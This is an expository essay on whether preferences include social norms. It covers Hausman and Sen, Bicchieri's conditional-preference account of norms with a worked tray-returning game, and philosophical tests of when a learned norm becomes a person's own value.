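Erna's choices violate context independence if "taking the nicer apple" counts as the same option whether or not there is a second apple in the basket. Hausman avoids this by describing the options more finely. His example is someone who prefers bread to cereal at breakfast when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there isn't. These preferences don't conflict if "bread when butter is available" and "bread when butter isn't available" are different alternatives.

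For Erna, let a be taking the nicer apple and leaving another, b taking the last apple, and x taking nothing. A single ranking now fits both choices:

u(a) > u(x) > u(b)

When the basket holds two apples, she can take one and leave the other (a), and she does. When it holds only one, she can take the last apple (b) or take nothing (x), and she takes nothing. She doesn't choose against her preference in either case.

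Hausman rejects Sen's alternative, in which Erna's manners restrict what she may take. He counts only facts about what a person *can* choose as constraints, and nothing stops Erna from taking the apple. He says the same of Sen's passenger with the window blind. In his view, she accepts the rules of courtesy, so she most prefers to lower the blind, and an observer who thinks otherwise has misdescribed her options. Lehtinen finds this unpersuasive. An observer may be wrong about the passenger's options, but she isn't, and it sounds odd to say that she preferred to lose the sun.

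Redescription also creates a problem, because the axioms don't limit it. If Erna takes an apple on Monday and refuses one from an identical basket on Tuesday, an economist can say that an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday are different options. If every option is made unique in this way, no series of choices can be inconsistent. Hausman accepts that the axioms lead toward this result. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he ate, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream will drip on his suit, so strictly speaking the axioms apply only to complete states of the world, and nobody can rank all of those. Hausman treats the requirement to rank them as an idealisation that does little harm when the choice is narrow and the setting hardly changes.

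The theory becomes testable again if the observer decides beforehand how to describe the options, using a hypothesis about what matters to the person. If Erna follows the rule "leave the last one for the others", she should also leave the last slice of cake, and she should take the last apple when she dines alone. If she just thought the single apple looked bruised, the observer would have no reason to expect either. These predictions come from the hypothesis about her manners, not from the axioms. Hausman's method therefore requires the same outside knowledge of norms that Sen said an observer must have before calling anyone's choices inconsistent.

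### Neither choice nor welfare

Hausman rejects both of the meanings that Sen found economists giving to "preference": what a person chooses, and what makes her better off.

A choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. In the example that Decancq quotes from the book, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He could actually have eloped with her, and he certainly doesn't prefer dying to that. Guala (2019) gives another example in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*. Tony and Vincent both go to the restaurant Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it better, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed. A diner who returns her tray because she wrongly thinks she would otherwise be fined is in Tony's position.

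People also have preferences about things they don't get to choose. A voter prefers one candidate to win, though no single voter picks the winner. According to Hausman, such preferences explain and predict votes better than past votes do, particularly when the candidates are new.

What people prefer can also differ from what is good for them. Hausman's Abigail may want the Republicans to control the United States Senate while correctly believing that it won't affect her interests. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Welfare, and Normative Economics*, adds that people often prefer what is bad for them. Some theorists hope to make preferences match welfare by "laundering" or purifying them, which means correcting for errors and manipulation. Decancq reports Hausman's reply that laundering can't remove one difficulty, which is that people care about things besides their own welfare, and that isn't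 an error.

Hausman concludes that preferences can be evidence of a person's welfare without constituting it. The evidence is good when people are well informed and thinking of their own interests. A choice made out of duty fails the second condition. Suppose Bea's welfare depends only on her comfort and how tidy the hall is. Returning her tray then satisfies her preference by a margin of 2 but leaves her 2 worse off.

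Decancq found this part of the argument hard to grasp because Hausman doesn't say precisely what makes something good for a person. The worry is reasonable, and it applies to Bea. If living by her convictions is part of a good life for her, her loss is smaller than 2 and may not be a loss at all. But we would need a theory of welfare, not just her choice, to show that.

### Must a preference be a state of mind?

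Hausman's critics mostly discuss what kind of thing a preference is and say little about norms. The answer still matters here because people often follow norms with little thought.

In *What Preferences Really Are*, the philosopher Erik Angner (2018) rejected both the claim that economists use "preferences" to mean total comparative evaluations and the claim that they should. He argued that preferences in economics need no explicit definition of the kind Hausman sought, although he credited Hausman with a useful model of the theory. Angner took Hausman to be saying that people form preferences by weighing many partial evaluations against one another, a view he thought cognitive science had largely refuted.

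Hausman replied in 2024 that he had never meant this, though he conceded that some of his wording invited that reading. People would need to do that much weighing only to have complete and transitive rankings of everything, and they don't have such rankings. Angner had also pointed out that leading post-war economists deliberately treated preferences as primitive and refused to connect them with anything subjective. Hausman agreed about the history but thought that those economists had misunderstood their own practice.

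Hausman's reply saves the theory but somewhat weakens the meaning of "evaluation". A diner might carry her tray to the rack out of habit, neither approving of the rule nor fearing anyone. If an evaluation is any ranking that influences choice, she has a total evaluation in favour of returning the tray. This sense of the word may be fine for predicting what she does, but it no longer suggests that she sees anything good in returning the tray, which is what most people would want to know when they ask whether she really prefers to.

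Johanna Thoma, a philosopher of decision theory, instead treats preferences as patterns of choice. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) concedes that economists must consult people's beliefs to say which options they are choosing between, but argues that preference can still be behavioural. On this view, Tony, for instance, is choosing from a set of restaurants that doesn't include Pizza Vesuvio. Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, and that an observer can't tell what either of them chose by watching where he eats. He also rejects defining preferences by what people *would* choose, because he thinks a disposition to choose toast over bran flakes if one believed both were on offer is already a mental preference.

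Another of Thoma's arguments starts from how finely economists must describe options. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) gives the example of drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To be consistent, her ranking must cover detailed options, such as coffee on a day without a meeting and with enough left for her flatmate. She doubts that a half-asleep person thinking only of coffee has any attitude to options described in such detail. Hausman answers that actual choices are no more finely described than attitudes are, so the difficulty favors neither side. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the half-asleep drinker has the detailed preference.

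In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) finds it surprising that the theory has lasted so long despite criticism from Sen, Hausman and others, and that philosophers have recently begun to defend it.

Guala agrees with Hausman that preferences aren't behaviour, but denies that they have to be mental. He regards them as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many causes. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time he is offered some, his stomach turns. The time after that, he remembers the illness and decides against the pizza, and later he refuses without thinking. In each case, it is correct to say that he has a preference against pepperoni pizza. Committees, crabs and robots can also have preferences in this sense. Hausman accepts this and now limits his mental account to human beings.

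Guala's pizza story fits norms well. Someone scolded for not returning a tray might return the next one out of embarrassment, the one after that on reflection, and the hundredth without noticing. "She prefers to return it" would be true each time, but we couldn't tell from it which stage she had reached.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

Lehtinen isn't sure that Hausman and Sen differ much. Both distinguish welfare, choice and motive, and they give the same explanation of why the passenger lowers her blind. He thinks their one real disagreement is over whether a person can choose against her preferences. In the passenger's case, even this looks largely verbal, because Sen uses "preference" for a ranking that leaves out her courtesy and Hausman uses it for one that includes it.

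Whether preferences include norms becomes more than a verbal question when following a norm requires a person to give up more. If the norm is one weight among others in a total ranking, a large enough inconvenience or bribe should outweigh it. If it restricts what she will consider, she may not respond to either at all. Guala notes that Sen's commitments tend to have this effect, for instance by making honest dealing insensitive to bribes. He adds that such conduct falls outside the theory of choice only if a person would stick to it no matter what she had to give up. A single ranking can represent very stubborn people by giving the norm a very large weight, so most of the evidence one could collect would be compatible with Hausman's model. The informative findings would be how large the weight is and whether it stays the same across settings.

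An awkward consequence of Hausman's concept is that observed choices, combined with reliable knowledge of what people believe, reveal their total rankings, at least roughly, but not the separate motives behind them. Thoma gives the example of a child who swaps one picture card for another. We may know that the child preferred the new card, with all its features, and still not know of any particular feature whether she chose the card "because of it, or in spite of it".

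Sometimes the hidden motive is a response to other people. In another of Guala's examples, Tony and Vince both give nothing towards a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony believes nobody else will give, and he is sorry that there won't be a fair, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. If they learned that all their neighbours were giving, Tony would probably give too, but Vince still wouldn't.

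## Bicchieri's account of norm-following as a conditional preference

Tony would probably give to the Christmas fair if he thought his neighbours were giving. Cristina Bicchieri built a theory of social norms on preferences of this kind. She argued in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people who follow a social norm do prefer to follow it, but only while they hold certain beliefs about other people.

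### The definition

Bicchieri defines a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the book's first chapter. The definition concerns a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P, for instance "return your tray", finishing a meal in a food hall, and the diners of a city. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P meet two conditions:

1. *Contingency*: the person knows that R exists and applies in situations of type S.
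2. *Conditional preference*: she prefers to follow R in those situations on condition that she has
   - (a) *empirical expectations*: she believes that enough people in P follow R; and either
   - (b) *normative expectations*: she believes that enough people in P expect her to follow R; or
   - (b′) *normative expectations with sanctions*: she believes that enough people expect her to follow R, want her to, and may reward or punish her.

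S must also be a mixed-motive game, in which people can all gain by cooperating but their interests partly conflict. Diners like a clean hall, but each would like to skip the walk to the rack.

Bicchieri doesn't specify how many people are "enough", and the number can differ from person to person. One diner may return her tray if half the hall does, another only if nearly everyone does. Both are conditional followers. A norm exists when there are enough conditional followers, even if few of them think their conditions hold. That could describe Singapore before enforcement, when most trays stayed on the tables although nearly all the residents surveyed favoured clearing up. A diner who looked around would have had little reason to believe that others followed the rule. The survey can't confirm that such a norm existed, because it had no question about whether people would return their trays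 if others did.

The word "expect" in condition (b) is ambiguous, since people may predict that a diner will return her tray or think that she ought to. Guala (2017), in *Review of Cristina Bicchieri's Norms in the wild*, points out that Bicchieri allowed both readings in 2006 and settled on "ought" in the 2017 book. The later definition also refers to a person's reference network, the people whose conduct and opinions matter to her in that situation, instead of the whole population.

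Conditional followers have different motives: some fear punishment, some want to please, and others accept that people are right to expect them to conform. Bicchieri thinks this last group keeps a norm going among anonymous strangers. She also describes women who dislike wearing a veil and don't believe that anyone ought to wear one, but wear it because they think everyone else expects them to. A person can therefore have a conditional preference for following a norm while disliking the norm itself.

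### Conventions, fashions and moral rules

Bicchieri sorts shared patterns of behaviour by the beliefs that people's preferences depend on:

| Kind of pattern | A person follows it only if she believes that | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collective habit | no such condition | Wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter |
| Moral rule | no such condition | Not killing people one dislikes |
| Descriptive norm | enough others follow it | Wearing a miniskirt in the 1960s |
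| Convention | enough others follow it | Traders' hand signals on a stock exchange |
| Social norm | enough others follow it and expect her to | Returning a tray |

A convention is a descriptive norm that people actually follow and that solves a coordination problem, so everyone does better by matching the others. A trader who invents her own hand signals fails to buy her shares, so nobody needs to scold her. The diner, by contrast, gains by leaving her tray when everyone else clears up.

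A convention may become a social norm when breaking it starts to hurt other people, as reckless driving does, and they begin to blame whoever breaks it. The same rule can also be social for one person and moral for another, since Bicchieri holds that this depends on the person's attitude to the rule. If Bea, the diner with a sense of duty, would return her tray in a hall where nobody else did, she treats the rule as a moral one. Bicchieri admits that people can abandon even moral commitments, and cites the testimony of concentration camp survivors. But she claims that other people's conformity isn't normally a good reason for obeying a moral rule.

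### A prisoner's dilemma with a norm

The book also contains a utility function for people who are sensitive to norms, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, write as follows:

U_i(s) = π_i(s) − k_i × max_{s₋ⱼ ∈ L₋ⱼ} max_{m ≠ j} {π_m(N_j(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − π_m(s), 0}

- s lists what every player does, and U_i(s) is the resulting utility to player i.
- π_i(s) is player i's material payoff, such as money or comfort.
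- j is a player who breaks the norm, possibly i herself, and s₋ⱼ is what everyone except j does.
- N_j(s₋ⱼ) is what the norm tells j to do, given what the others do. L₋ⱼ is the set of cases in which the norm tells j anything at all.
- m is any player other than j. The expression in braces is what m loses because j broke the norm, or zero if m loses nothing.
- The two "max" signs pick out the largest such loss.
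- k_i, which is zero or more, is the norm weight, or how much player i minds that loss.

In Bicchieri's model, a person's utility is her material payoff minus k times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone other than the person who broke it.

Suppose two diners share a table, with the material payoffs that Bicchieri uses in her own example. The norm tells each of them to clear up if the other does. From the point of view of one diner, the outcomes are:

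| Outcome | Material payoff | Utility | Utility if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| We both clear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| We both leave our trays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I leave mine, you clear yours | 4 | 4 − 2k | 0 |
| I clear mine, you leave yours | 0 | 0 − 2k | −4 |

If I leave my tray while you clear yours, you get 0 when you could have had 2, so I subtract 2k. I subtract the same amount when you do this to me, because k covers my dislike of being wronged as well as of doing wrong. If we both leave our trays, neither of us breaks the norm, because it applies only to someone whose partner clears up.

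The material payoffs alone make this a prisoner's dilemma, since leaving the tray gives a diner more whether the other clears (4 against 2) or leaves (1 against 0). With k = 2, clearing is better if the other clears (2 against 0), and leaving is better if the other leaves (1 against −4). This makes it a coordination game with two equilibria, both clearing and both leaving, where neither diner could do better by changing only her own act. The change happens only if k is above 1 for both diners, because leaving when the other clears (4 − 2k) must be worse than clearing (2).

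The diner usually has to act before she knows what the other will do. If she thinks the other will clear with probability p, clearing is worth 2p − 4(1 − p) to her and leaving is worth 1 − p. She should clear if p is above 5/7, about 71%. Bicchieri says a probability above one half is enough, but that is too low for these payoffs. The general threshold is (2k + 1)/(4k − 1), which approaches one half only as k becomes very large. So someone who cares more about the norm needs less assurance that others will follow it, but she must still think it more likely than not.

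Bicchieri's utility function leaves out part of her definition of a social norm. It measures a breach by the material loss to other players, so it gives no weight to the norm of wearing a veil unless the modeller counts other people's displeasure as a loss. It also has no separate term for normative expectations. In 2015 Bicchieri and Sontuoso published a version in which the norm term disappears when a player doesn't believe the others will follow some rule. Players in that version can also be unsure which rule applies.

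Bicchieri uses the same game to separate norm-following from kindness. Suppose the second diner waits and then does the opposite of what the first one does. If the cost is small, a benevolent first diner would rather clear up and be taken advantage of than take advantage of the other. A diner who only follows the norm has no reason to clear up, and with k = 2 she leaves her tray, because leaving it gives her 0 and clearing it gives her −4.

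### What the conditional follower prefers

On this account, "Does she prefer to return her tray?" is an incomplete question. Let E be a hall where she believes that others return their trays and expect her to, and let O be a hall where she believes neither. Her preferences are:

u(return, E) > u(leave, E)

u(leave, O) > u(return, O)

Both can stay the same for years. She has a stable ranking of pairs, each combining an act and an expectation, but no single ranking of returning against leaving. If an observer recorded only her acts, the preference they inferred would depend on which halls she ate in.

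Hausman could still give her a total ranking by describing her options in more detail, as with Erna's apples. Bicchieri's definition gives two differences to include: what others do and what others think one should do.

Guala thinks it odd, though, to make the preference itself depend on a belief. If John wants to conform when Jane does, he cares about what Jane will do, and his beliefs about her should affect only his action. The worked example supports Guala, since its utilities depended on what the other diner did, and p mattered only when the first diner had to choose. Strictly, then, the first diner ranks pairs of an act and a social situation, and she uses her expectations to judge which situation she is probably in.

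Hall O is a social situation too, even though nobody there expects anything of her. She leaves her tray partly because other people leave theirs, so her behaviour there doesn't by itself show what she truly prefers. Bicchieri imagines asking a man who always tells the truth whether he would continue if he found that people systematically lie. If he replies that it would be stupid to, he has learned that his honesty depends on other people's honesty, not that he was secretly a liar all along. Similarly, when someone carries an umbrella only in the rain, her going without one on dry days doesn't reveal her true attitude to umbrellas.

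The diner would stop returning her tray if nobody expected it, and a woman who wears a veil because it is expected would likewise stop wearing it. The veil still seems to be a counterexample, because the woman's stopping appears to reveal something important. The two differ in which situation they prefer. The diner would rather clear up among people who clear up than leave her tray among people who leave theirs (2 against 1 in the example). The woman would rather go without a veil where nobody expects one than wear it where everybody does. Her choice in the absence of expectations is informative because she wants to be rid of the norm. An observer has to learn this separately, since her choices within each situation don't show which situation she would rather be in.

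Measuring a conditional preference is also harder than defining one. Researchers can use the strategy method, which asks people what they would do in response to each possible choice by another player. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, found that people in a prisoner's dilemma answered more selfishly under this method than their beliefs predicted for simultaneous choices. The method also made the norm "match others' behaviour" salient instead of "give half". So the ranking researchers record may depend on how they ask. Researchers can instead change what people expect and observe what they do, as Bicchieri and Erte Xiao did in an experiment.

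Bicchieri contrasts conditional preferences with a fixed taste for fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*, reports that the most common offers are 40% to 50%. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, the most common offer is nothing and the average is about 20%. A stable preference for equal shares should produce similar offers in both games. The comparison is stronger evidence against such a preference than it is for norms, because a selfish player also has a reason to offer more when the other can refuse. *Fairness and Social Norms*, a commentary on Bicchieri's book, argues that her theory can't explain the ultimatum results without a theory of fairness.

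### Following a norm without thinking about others

People who join a queue rarely consider what the others in it expect. Guala gives the example of a waiting room with a no-smoking sign. Visitors don't smoke, mainly because of the sign, and they wonder what the others think only when somebody lights a cigarette. He concludes that expectations play a minor role in ordinary compliance, and that Bicchieri really has two accounts, one for routine behaviour and one for when something goes wrong.

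Bicchieri agrees that compliance is often automatic. She calls her definition a "rational reconstruction" and treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that people may notice only when something surprises them. She borrows the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a habit is under a person's rational control if the person would drop it once it stopped serving their desires. Guala draws on Pettit's work to suggest a similar defence, that expectations may explain why a pattern of behaviour would survive a disturbance even if they don't produce it from day to day.

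This defence works only for people who would change their habits if others stopped conforming. If a diner keeps returning her tray for years in a hall where everyone else has stopped, her preference isn't conditional in Bicchieri's sense. Asking diners what they would do may not help much in identifying conditional preferences. Bicchieri cites experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, and did not realise that the bystanders affected them.

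### Motives that come from the norm itself

In *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, Kelly and Davis argue that humans have evolved mental mechanisms for picking up the norms around them. They claim that a person who has fully acquired a norm is motivated to follow it for its own sake and to punish people who break it. They think Bicchieri's definition covers an important subset of norms, but not all of them. In their view, she also treats this intrinsic motivation as special to morality, when it also accompanies norms of etiquette, religion and grammar.

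Kelly and Davis add that "intrinsic motivation is not unconditional compliance", so their view is easier to combine with Bicchieri's than it first appears. Why someone follows a rule is a different question from when she follows it. A diner may return her tray simply because it is the right thing to do here, but feel no motivation to do so in a country where nobody does. Her preference would be conditional, but she wouldn't be returning the tray to gain approval or avoid a scolding. In Bicchieri's account, norm-followers who accept others' expectations as legitimate already come close to this.

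Shaun Nichols raised a more direct objection. In *Emotions, norms, and the genealogy of fairness* (2010), he agreed that norms, including one of equal division, help explain behaviour in economic games, but argued that some people want to follow such norms even when they don't expect others to. Bicchieri replied to him, and to comments by Gintis and by Skyrms and Zollman, in *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior* (2010). She discussed how social norms relate to personal ones, how game theory should represent norms, and what models of how norms emerge should show about normative expectations.

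The 2006 book already allows for the people Nichols describes. Bicchieri says that some people uphold a rule of reciprocity for deep moral reasons even when others betray them, while others would drop it where people constantly break it. Equal division can likewise be a personal norm for one player and a social norm for another, so two people who split the money equally may have different preferences. The definition requires only that enough people have the conditional preference, so Nichols's objection matters most if few do.

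### Preferences as attributions

The economist Timur Kuran explains some sudden social changes by supposing that people had been hiding their true preferences, which seems to require a private preference behind the public one. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, try to reconcile Kuran with Bicchieri using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of the mind. On this view, beliefs and preferences are states that people attribute to one another, and to themselves, to make sense of behaviour and coordinate it, rather than hidden inner states that an observer has to uncover.

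Ross and Wang treat a purely private preference as an idealisation. Someone who praises a norm in public and mocks it among friends expresses conflicting preferences in two reference networks. A student who drinks heavily because she thinks everyone does may have no view at all on whether students should, and Ross and Wang see no reason to attribute one to her.

Ross and Wang's account fits the student better than it fits a woman who hates a custom and has never told anyone. They allow that she can attribute beliefs to herself in secret, but they see little use for wholly private preferences in social science. They seem to dismiss such preferences too quickly, because her dislike could still affect what she does if she gets the chance to leave.

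They also doubt that Bicchieri's unconditional moral rules are common. If someone declared it morally wrong to sign documents in green ink and nobody else agreed, she would seem to have misunderstood what morality is. The example suggests that a moral conviction needs some community in which it makes sense. But Bicchieri's distinction depends only on whether a person would give up her conviction if that community did, and the example doesn't show that she would.

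## When a norm learned from others becomes a person's own value: philosophical accounts

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill complained that his contemporaries asked what people of their station usually did instead of what they themselves would prefer. In his view, it didn't occur to them to have "any inclination, except for what is customary", so they weren't giving up what they liked for the sake of custom.

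Mill's conformist differs from someone who obeys against her inclination. A diner who dislikes returning her tray but gives in to the people around her still has a wish of her own, and she would leave the tray if their expectations disappeared. Mill's conformist has no contrary wish, so if the old custom disappeared, she would look around for the new one. There may therefore be no answer to what she would choose if others' expectations had no influence on her.

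Mill offered no evidence that most people were like this, and he didn't object to custom as such. He thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, and he regarded customs as presumptive evidence of what other people's experience had taught them. But their experience might be too narrow, they might have misread it, or a custom that suited them might not suit someone else. Mill wrote that a person who follows a custom only because it is the custom "makes no choice", and he thought that doing so doesn't develop the person's judgment, even if the custom is good and suits him.

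Mill allowed that people can follow custom intelligently, so on his view a desire can come from custom and still be a person's own. He called desires a person's own if they express his nature "as it has been developed and modified by his own culture", where "culture" means self-cultivation. This test is hard to apply to adults because nobody has ever seen an adult's nature apart from her education. Later philosophers have mostly looked for other tests.

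### Three people who conform

Three invented people make these tests easier to compare.

A widow wears black for a year after her husband's death, as her mother did. The neighbours would hardly comment if she wore something else, but she has never considered it.

A woman gives up her engineering career to look after her parents. They taught her that a daughter's plans come second to her family's needs, and she believes it. They didn't teach her brothers the same about sons. She now has no income, and her relatives would disown her if she went back to work.

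An employee laughs at his boss's jokes. He finds them dull, but the boss decides on promotions, and the employee thinks a good salary is well worth a laugh. He could find another job within weeks.

### Endorsing a motive and valuing an act

Harry Frankfurt proposed an influential test in a 1971 essay, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982) alongside one of Watson's own. Frankfurt distinguished wanting to do something from wanting a particular desire to move you to act, which he called a second-order volition. On his account, a person acts of her own free will if she does what she wants to do because she wants to do it, and the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by.

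Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wants his desire to abstain to win. The "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. He couldn't stop if he tried, but Frankfurt held that he takes the drug of his own free will. Frankfurt added that he may be fully responsible for taking it even if someone else deliberately made him an addict. The origin of a desire therefore doesn't matter on this test.

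The daughter passes Frankfurt's test because she wants her sense of duty to move her. The employee also passes because he wants his interest in the salary to determine whether he laughs. The widow's case is less clear. Frankfurt didn't require people to deliberate, so she passes if she is glad to be moved by loyalty to her husband's memory. If she has no attitude to what moves her, she is what Frankfurt called a "wanton" in this respect.

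Watson objected to Frankfurt that people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on. He defined a person's *valuational system* as the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what to do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that actually move her to act. She acts freely when the judgment and the motive agree. Her values are the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life.

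Watson's account is especially useful for norms because he saw that upbringing can leave people with desires that only resemble values. Someone may feel unable to move away from her family, and guilty at the thought, without judging that she ought to stay. People often express such desires in moral language, but in Watson's view wanting something because of one's upbringing isn't the same as valuing it. Guilt is therefore poor evidence that a norm has become a person's own. If the daughter stayed at home out of guilt while thinking she should return to engineering, she would fail Watson's test. She passes because she agrees with the norm, and the widow passes too if she would calmly defend the custom.

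The employee judges that he should laugh, so his act comes from his values. But he values his salary, not flattery, and would stop laughing once his boss retired. The choice is therefore his own, even though he hasn't adopted the norm as one of his values.

Watson conceded that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone values something or merely desires it, since anyone who values something is also disposed to pursue it. For example, a daughter who stays at home out of conviction behaves the same way as one who stays out of guilt.

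### Learning where a desire came from

John Christman made the history of a desire part of the test. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his original version, which has three conditions:

1. The person didn't resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance didn't result from factors that inhibit self-reflection, and wouldn't have done so.
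3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, Christman extended the test from desires to values and character traits. He later changed its central condition. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he argues that a person is autonomous with respect to a trait only if she wouldn't feel deeply alienated from it if she reflected on how it developed. Being alienated from a trait means feeling constricted by it, as if by an outside force, and wanting to reject it. Christman gives the example of a revolutionary who is devoted to the cause only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous, even if she never learns it.

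The employee may be in her position. Suppose he thinks of his laughter as a bargain, but it comes partly from an old fear. As a boy he laughed to calm a violent father, and he has laughed for people in authority ever since, though he has forgotten how the habit began. If remembering this would disgust him and make him want to be rid of the habit, he fails Christman's test, although he passes Frankfurt's and Watson's.

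The widow almost certainly passes Christman's test, because few people would be upset to learn they had copied their mothers. The daughter already knows how her parents raised her, and may think it unfair that they asked nothing of her brothers. That alone doesn't count against her, because Christman asks what she thinks of the trait in light of its history, not of the history itself. He says he could find his own upbringing too restrictive and still accept how he turned out.

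Her reflection must also be free of distortion. Christman's examples of distorting factors include drugs, torture, and an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. Paul Benson's objection to the original version was that some norms are so deeply ingrained that people wouldn't have resisted them even if they had watched themselves acquire them. This could be true of the daughter. Whether she passes Christman's test depends on what would have happened at home if she had asked why her brothers were exempt.

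Another difficulty, which Quante (2012) raises in *Autonomous by default*, is that Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation. Most people have mixed feelings about their upbringing that fall somewhere between full endorsement and revulsion. Nearly everyone passes the test if only deep alienation counts, but counting milder discomfort makes it as demanding as the tests Christman wanted to replace. Quante would instead presume that people are autonomous and ask for justification only when there is a specific reason for doubt.

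When people reflect on their feelings, they may also interpret them through a learned norm and misjudge what they want. Christman discusses Thomas Hardy's character Jude, who is in love with his cousin Sue but still married to someone else. Jude reflects on his feelings in light of his Christian upbringing and decides that they are only a relative's concern. His jealousy and cold sweats are a better guide to what he wants. This is a problem for both Watson and Christman, because people often learn a norm together with the words they use to judge themselves.

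### Looking at circumstances and at the norm itself

Marina Oshana argues that autonomy requires actual power over the choices that shape one's life, as well as command over one's motives. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, reports that Oshana's requirements include enough options that nobody can coerce the person into caring for others. By this standard, the daughter isn't autonomous, however gladly she nurses her parents, because she lacks these options. A large inheritance could make her autonomous without changing any of her opinions.

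Oshana's test therefore doesn't show whether a duty is the person's own value. It is more useful for judging how much to infer from a choice. If a woman would lose her home by leaving, her staying is weak evidence that she believes in family duty, even if she does believe in it.

Natalie Stoljar looks at the norm's content. She starts from the "feminist intuition" that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous" (quoted in Lee 2022, *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*). This applies to the daughter's preference but not the employee's. It might also apply to the widow's, if the custom required widows but not widowers to wear black for years. Khader notes that Stoljar later also required that people be able to break oppressive norms without loss, which the daughter can't do.

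Critics reply that such theories confuse governing oneself with governing oneself rightly. A person can hold a bad value that is her own. The objection is strong here because a test that depends on whether a norm is just can't serve as independent evidence of what someone values.

Benson's approach is less direct. In his work from the 1990s, he held that an autonomous person must regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, he described an excitable, imaginative woman whose physician husband treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him and the medical opinion behind him, and she loses confidence in her own judgment. Benson thinks she has lost her autonomy, even though she can still reason well. The daughter passes this test if she thinks she is entitled to decide about her life and has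 decided on duty, but not if she has concluded that her opinion doesn't matter. The test misses people who hold an oppressive norm with confidence. A student who spends much of her time and money on her looks, because she accepts that they determine her worth, may be ready to defend herself.

The verdicts on the three people are as follows:

| Test | Widow | Daughter | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
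| Wants this motive to move her or him (Frankfurt) | Passes if she has any view of her motives | Passes | Passes |
| Calmly judges the act best (Watson) | Passes | Passes | Passes, but doesn't value flattery |
| Wouldn't disown the motive on learning its history (Christman) | Passes | Depends on whether she could question her upbringing | Fails |
| Has real power over her or his life (Oshana) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
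| Preference free of oppressive norms of femininity (Stoljar) | Passes unless the custom binds only women | Fails | Passes |
| Feels competent to answer for her or his conduct (Benson) | Passes | Depends on whether she thinks her opinion counts | Passes |

The philosophers disagree most about the daughter. Frankfurt and Oshana could agree on all the facts about her and still give opposite answers, because Frankfurt asks about her relation to her motives and Oshana asks about her power to live differently.

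### Preferences that adapt to what is possible

The daughter may also have stopped wanting what she couldn't have. Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster restricted the term to an unconscious process that spares a person the discomfort of wanting something they can't have. If the daughter loved engineering until her father fell ill, and now sincerely says that it always bored her, she resembles the fox.

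Martha Nussbaum extends the idea to preferences that people acquire through lifelong habituation. She describes Vasanti, a poor woman in India who stayed with a husband who beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Unlike the fox, someone in her position may never have wanted anything else. That makes her more like Mill's conformist, and makes it harder to say what she would have preferred.

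An outsider can also mistake a bargain for an adapted preference. The philosopher Uma Narayan described the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and mobility, but they value the standing it gives them. Khader adds that some of them depend on income from a shrine, and that this income depends on their visible purity. Such a woman has weighed her options much as the employee has, with more to lose, and her preferences need not have changed without her awareness.

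Many philosophers think it is insulting to discount preferences formed under oppression. If a competent woman says that her way of life matters to her, a theorist who says the preference isn't really hers is contradicting her about her own life. Sperry (2013), in *Dupes of Patriarchy*, argues against Stoljar and Anita Superson, who judge that some women living under oppression don't act on their own desires. Others, including Stoljar, reply that calling a choice non-autonomous need not disrespect the person who made it.

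Judging that someone lacks autonomy seems insulting mainly because of what people do with that judgment. Philosophers commonly use autonomy to determine whose decisions others must not interfere with. Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions* (2009), argues that a theory cannot serve this purpose if it makes certain social relations necessary for autonomy, because the people with the least power would then also lose their protection from interference. Khader agrees, and points out that overriding oppressed women's decisions can leave them poorer, reinforce the belief that they are bad judges of their interests, and silence those who know most about the problem. In earlier work, she defined adaptive preferences so that they can be autonomous.

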